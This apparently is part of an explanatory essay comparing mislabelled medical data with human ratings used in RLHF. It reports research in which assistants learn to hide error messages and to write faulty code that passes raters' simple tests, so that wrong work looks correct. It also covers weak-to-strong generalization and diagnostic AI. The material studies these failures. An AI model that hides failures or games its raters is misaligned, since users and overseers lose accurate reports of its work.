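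G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

Here s is what the system did, and o(s) is the part of it that raters see. B is the probability raters assign to each course of events, s′, that could have produced what they see. RLHF therefore rewards a system for how good its work looks to someone with those beliefs.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that has to install two pieces of software. For the second, it can skip the installation, try it normally, or try it with a command that hides error messages. In a version with invented numbers, the installation works half the time, and success is worth 10 points, skipping 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8. When the log does not mention the second program, raters think there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the installation, so they value such a log at −2.

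| Assistant's behaviour | Real average value | Average value to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |
| Tries it and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries it and hides errors | 1 | 4 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors unless raters who saw an empty log always put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%. Lang and colleagues calculated a threshold of this kind for their own version, and a simulated assistant changed its behaviour exactly at that point. The raters' mistake resembles that of a developer who counts patients without a diagnosis code as healthy.

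The main theorem covers cases where RLHF selects a behaviour that is not the best according to the true values. If what raters see is fully determined by what happened, that behaviour must have at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means that it wins approval by making raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour. *Overjustification* means that it does worse work in a way that keeps raters from underestimating it, such as printing a long, unwanted log to show that an installation succeeded. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

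The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them would not solve the problem. Lang and colleagues also assume that raters choose sensibly based on what they can see, an assumption the researchers consider optimistic. They show, however, that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it. Nobody knows that much, but warning raters about known ways a system can mislead them could still help.

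Another remedy is to account for the raters' limited view during training. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given information about what raters saw and believed found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. Even this version cannot always recover the true values. In the installation example, a success looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can never learn from the ratings whether raters would value the two differently. Medical developers face the same difficulty when they try to separate the probability of disease from the recording propensity using diagnosis codes alone.

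### Did RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested real raters on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and took roughly 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the right verdicts because people without a time limit had answered the reading questions and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

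The table shows how often raters approved of wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of arguments for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | People's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

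Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. Raters had not become careless. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when judging the model trained with RLHF.

The programming task shows how a model can learn to exploit a habit that raters share. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Its faulty programs could then pass all the tests that raters wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

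The researchers' correlations suggest that raters shared many of their mistakes. Raters' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes had been independent, two raters' verdicts would have been correlated only because each was correlated with the truth, and the correlation between them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could not recognise a correct answer. Under these conditions, the model could not learn to answer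 correctly, and training could reward little except sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then trained a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%. With the newer model but the passage still cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

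The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real raters also lack information. But their study did not mention this, and developers would normally give a reward model the text it needs. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they illustrate the theory of Lang and colleagues, since a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a rater with partial information.

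The re-examination casts less doubt on the programming result. The training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training, nor did they repeat the tests with human raters for either task. An accuracy of 72% is also compatible with more convincing mistakes, as in the moderate-training column above, where accuracy and false approvals rise together. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this experiment to measure how often that happens.

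Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true verdicts. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. A better label helped here, as it did for the anaemia models trained on blood tests.

### Students that outperform their teachers

If models could only copy their teachers, nobody could train a system to do better than people by using people's judgments. Several experiments contradict this. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The weak model stands in for a human who supervises a system more capable than they are. The strong models did better than their teachers and recovered part of the gap, which researchers measure as

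(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

In a similar calculation for UK Biobank, with random testing in place of the teacher, the recorded-label models also recovered part of the gap between random testing and the measured-label model, with 59% for diabetes, 71% for kidney disease and 56% for anaemia. Everyone they found had disease that doctors had not recorded, so these models also went beyond their teachers.

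Burns and colleagues also studied when a student model copies its teacher's errors. A student can copy an error only if it can predict it, just as the model in the earlier two-group example could learn the slow group's delay only if it could tell the groups apart. A more capable student may be better at predicting its teacher's mistakes. Human mistakes may be especially easy for it to predict because the text it learned from contains many of them, so experiments with a small model as the teacher could underestimate how much a student would copy human raters' errors.

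*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how far a student model's errors can differ from its teacher's, so a poor teacher still restricts how well the student can perform. Too much training on the teacher's labels also makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. When the task is to predict a number or a probability distribution, the student can, under certain assumptions, outperform the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement could equally mean that the student is wrong.

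The improvement is easy to check in chess. *Transcendence* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, describes models that learned from records of human games and then played better than the people in those games. The models did this at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose its most likely move more often than the move's assigned probability would dictate.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 10% choose each of six bad moves. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the best move, because that move is the most common. But if the other 60% of players all choose the same bad move, the model at low temperature always plays that move and does worse than the average player.

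Players can also differ in what they know. If some understand openings and others endgames, a model may learn the best part of each player's game, as long as the players who lack the knowledge make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that their method produced new abstract reasoning. They attribute the gain to removing errors, but the method cannot remove an error that every player makes.

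### An AI system that outperforms doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO did better than individual physicians on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft announced the results in October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who could not.

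*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers turned each published case into a simulation. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate language model has access to the case file and provides only the information requested. If the file lacks a test result, this model generates a fictional one that fits the case. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and its grades mostly matched those of physicians who checked a sample.

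MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading theory and one who objects to unnecessary tests. In the earlier study, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without this panel, so most of the ability came from the underlying model. Nori and colleagues suggest that such models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. If so, they may benefit, like the chess models, from learning from many experts who know different things.

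Memorisation probably does not explain the results. The researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had settled on their methods. Most of these cases appeared after the underlying models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. The comparison with doctors has clearer limits, because the physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

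All of these cases also ended in a confirmed diagnosis, so they could not include a patient whose disease every doctor missed. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Like the back-dated diagnoses of rare diseases, these cases show that a model can do better than the doctors who saw a patient early on, but only for patients whom a doctor eventually diagnosed correctly.

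MAI-DxO scored 80% on a second set of more typical emergency cases, and physicians scored 47%, which partly answers the objection about rarity. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model was given patients' histories from emergency rooms. The model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. But KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's emergency cases came from a large database of admissions. The "correct" answers were therefore presumably the recorded diagnoses, so if the hospital misdiagnosed a patient, a system that found the real disease would be marked wrong.

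Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of patients with physicians' independent assessments. Agreement between them would be reassuring but could not reveal a disease that both missed. Following the patients for some months could reveal some of these cases, just as later events reveal some missed strokes.

### Judgments with no equivalent of a blood test

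Researchers could count unrecorded cases of anaemia because a machine can measure haemoglobin without relying on a doctor's judgment. Some of the judgments used to train AI systems can be checked in a similar way. A computer can run a program against a full set of tests, check a formal proof or play out a chess game, and a forecast can be compared with what happened.

For other judgments, the best available check is a more careful human judgment. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people with unlimited time. This is a much better standard than one person with three minutes, but it would not reveal a misunderstanding that careful readers share. Likewise, doctors who review the full records of patients with suspected sepsis would not catch a mistake they all make.

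Sometimes a person's reaction is what matters. If a user wants a more cheerful birthday message, only the user can say whether it is cheerful enough, just as only the patient can feel their knee pain. Even then, the user's immediate approval may differ from what they think later. Someone may enjoy flattering comments on a business plan but regret them after the business fails.

Questions of value are harder still. A rater may have to decide whether an assistant should help with a cruel joke, or how it should weigh a customer's privacy against a relative's safety. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have answers independent of what people think. If they do, all the raters could share a moral error, as whole societies once did about slavery, and researchers would have no test to detect it. If they don't, there may be no correct standards to test the raters' standards against.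 Either way, a rater can be wrong by their own standards, for example by approving an answer they would reject after learning one more fact. Researchers can test for that kind of error by giving raters the fact and asking again.

Disagreement about values also differs from disagreement about measurements. When two laboratories report different haemoglobin levels for one blood sample, at least one has made an error, and averaging the results is sensible. When two groups of raters disagree about a joke on religion, the average mostly reflects the larger group's view. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a single rater with fixed values. They note that this could fit a company whose raters follow written rules, but somebody still has to choose the rules.

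Medical measurements also contain decisions, so the contrast with medicine is only partial. A committee chose the HbA1c threshold for diabetes, and the number of sepsis cases depends heavily on which official definition researchers use. But once people agree on a threshold, a laboratory can apply it to everyone, including patients no doctor suspected of having the disease. With an agreed rule that AI assistants should be "fair", a person or another model still has to judge whether a response follows it.

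### Which medical remedies carry over

Checking a random sample also works well for human judgments of AI systems wherever a better check exists. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings from people who see part of a system's work with a few expensive ones from people who see all of it. In UK Biobank, training on blood tests from a random tenth of participants did about as well as, or better than, correcting everyone's diagnosis codes. The sample has to be random because checking only the answers that raters found suspicious would miss the mistakes that convinced them.

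Detecting rare failures takes large samples. If 1% of a system's tasks contain a hidden error, about 300 full checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the same chance takes about 30,000 checks. Developers also have to repeat the checks as training continues, because each round can change the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

Developers can correct a label in hindsight only if someone discovers the error. If a rater approves a program that crashes a month later, the developer can change its label to "wrong", much as researchers count a patient with a late porphyria diagnosis as a case from the start. This method is less reliable for an AI system than for a disease, because the system's own behaviour can affect whether anybody discovers the failure. An assistant that suppresses error messages, for example, makes a later correction less likely.

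The easiest remedy to adopt may be testing a system against something other than its training label. A developer who judged the models of Wen and colleagues by human approval would have seen steady progress, even though accuracy had barely changed. Similarly, a hospital that judged anaemia models by later diagnoses would have chosen the wrong one. A test of correctness needs fewer examples than training does, only enough to show whether approval and correctness are diverging. Like the health-cost researchers, a developer can sometimes change the training label too, for example by rewarding a coding assistant for passing hidden tests instead of pleasing the user.

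The statistical corrections carry over less well. A correction for missed diagnoses needs the recording propensity, which researchers can estimate by testing some patients. The equivalent for RLHF is what raters believe about things they cannot see. Those beliefs vary from person to person, and Lang and colleagues point out that nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex task. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, provided that knowing the beliefs completely would have been enough to recover the true values. They suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them, such as whether the installation worked.

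When raters judge questions of value in a hurry, collecting more careful judgments on a random sample of cases can show whether their answers differ from what they would think with more time and information. Hindsight can show that an action had bad effects, but people may still disagree about how bad they were. Methods that correct medical labels using a known rate of disease have no equivalent here, because no survey can establish what share of a system's moral judgments are wrong.
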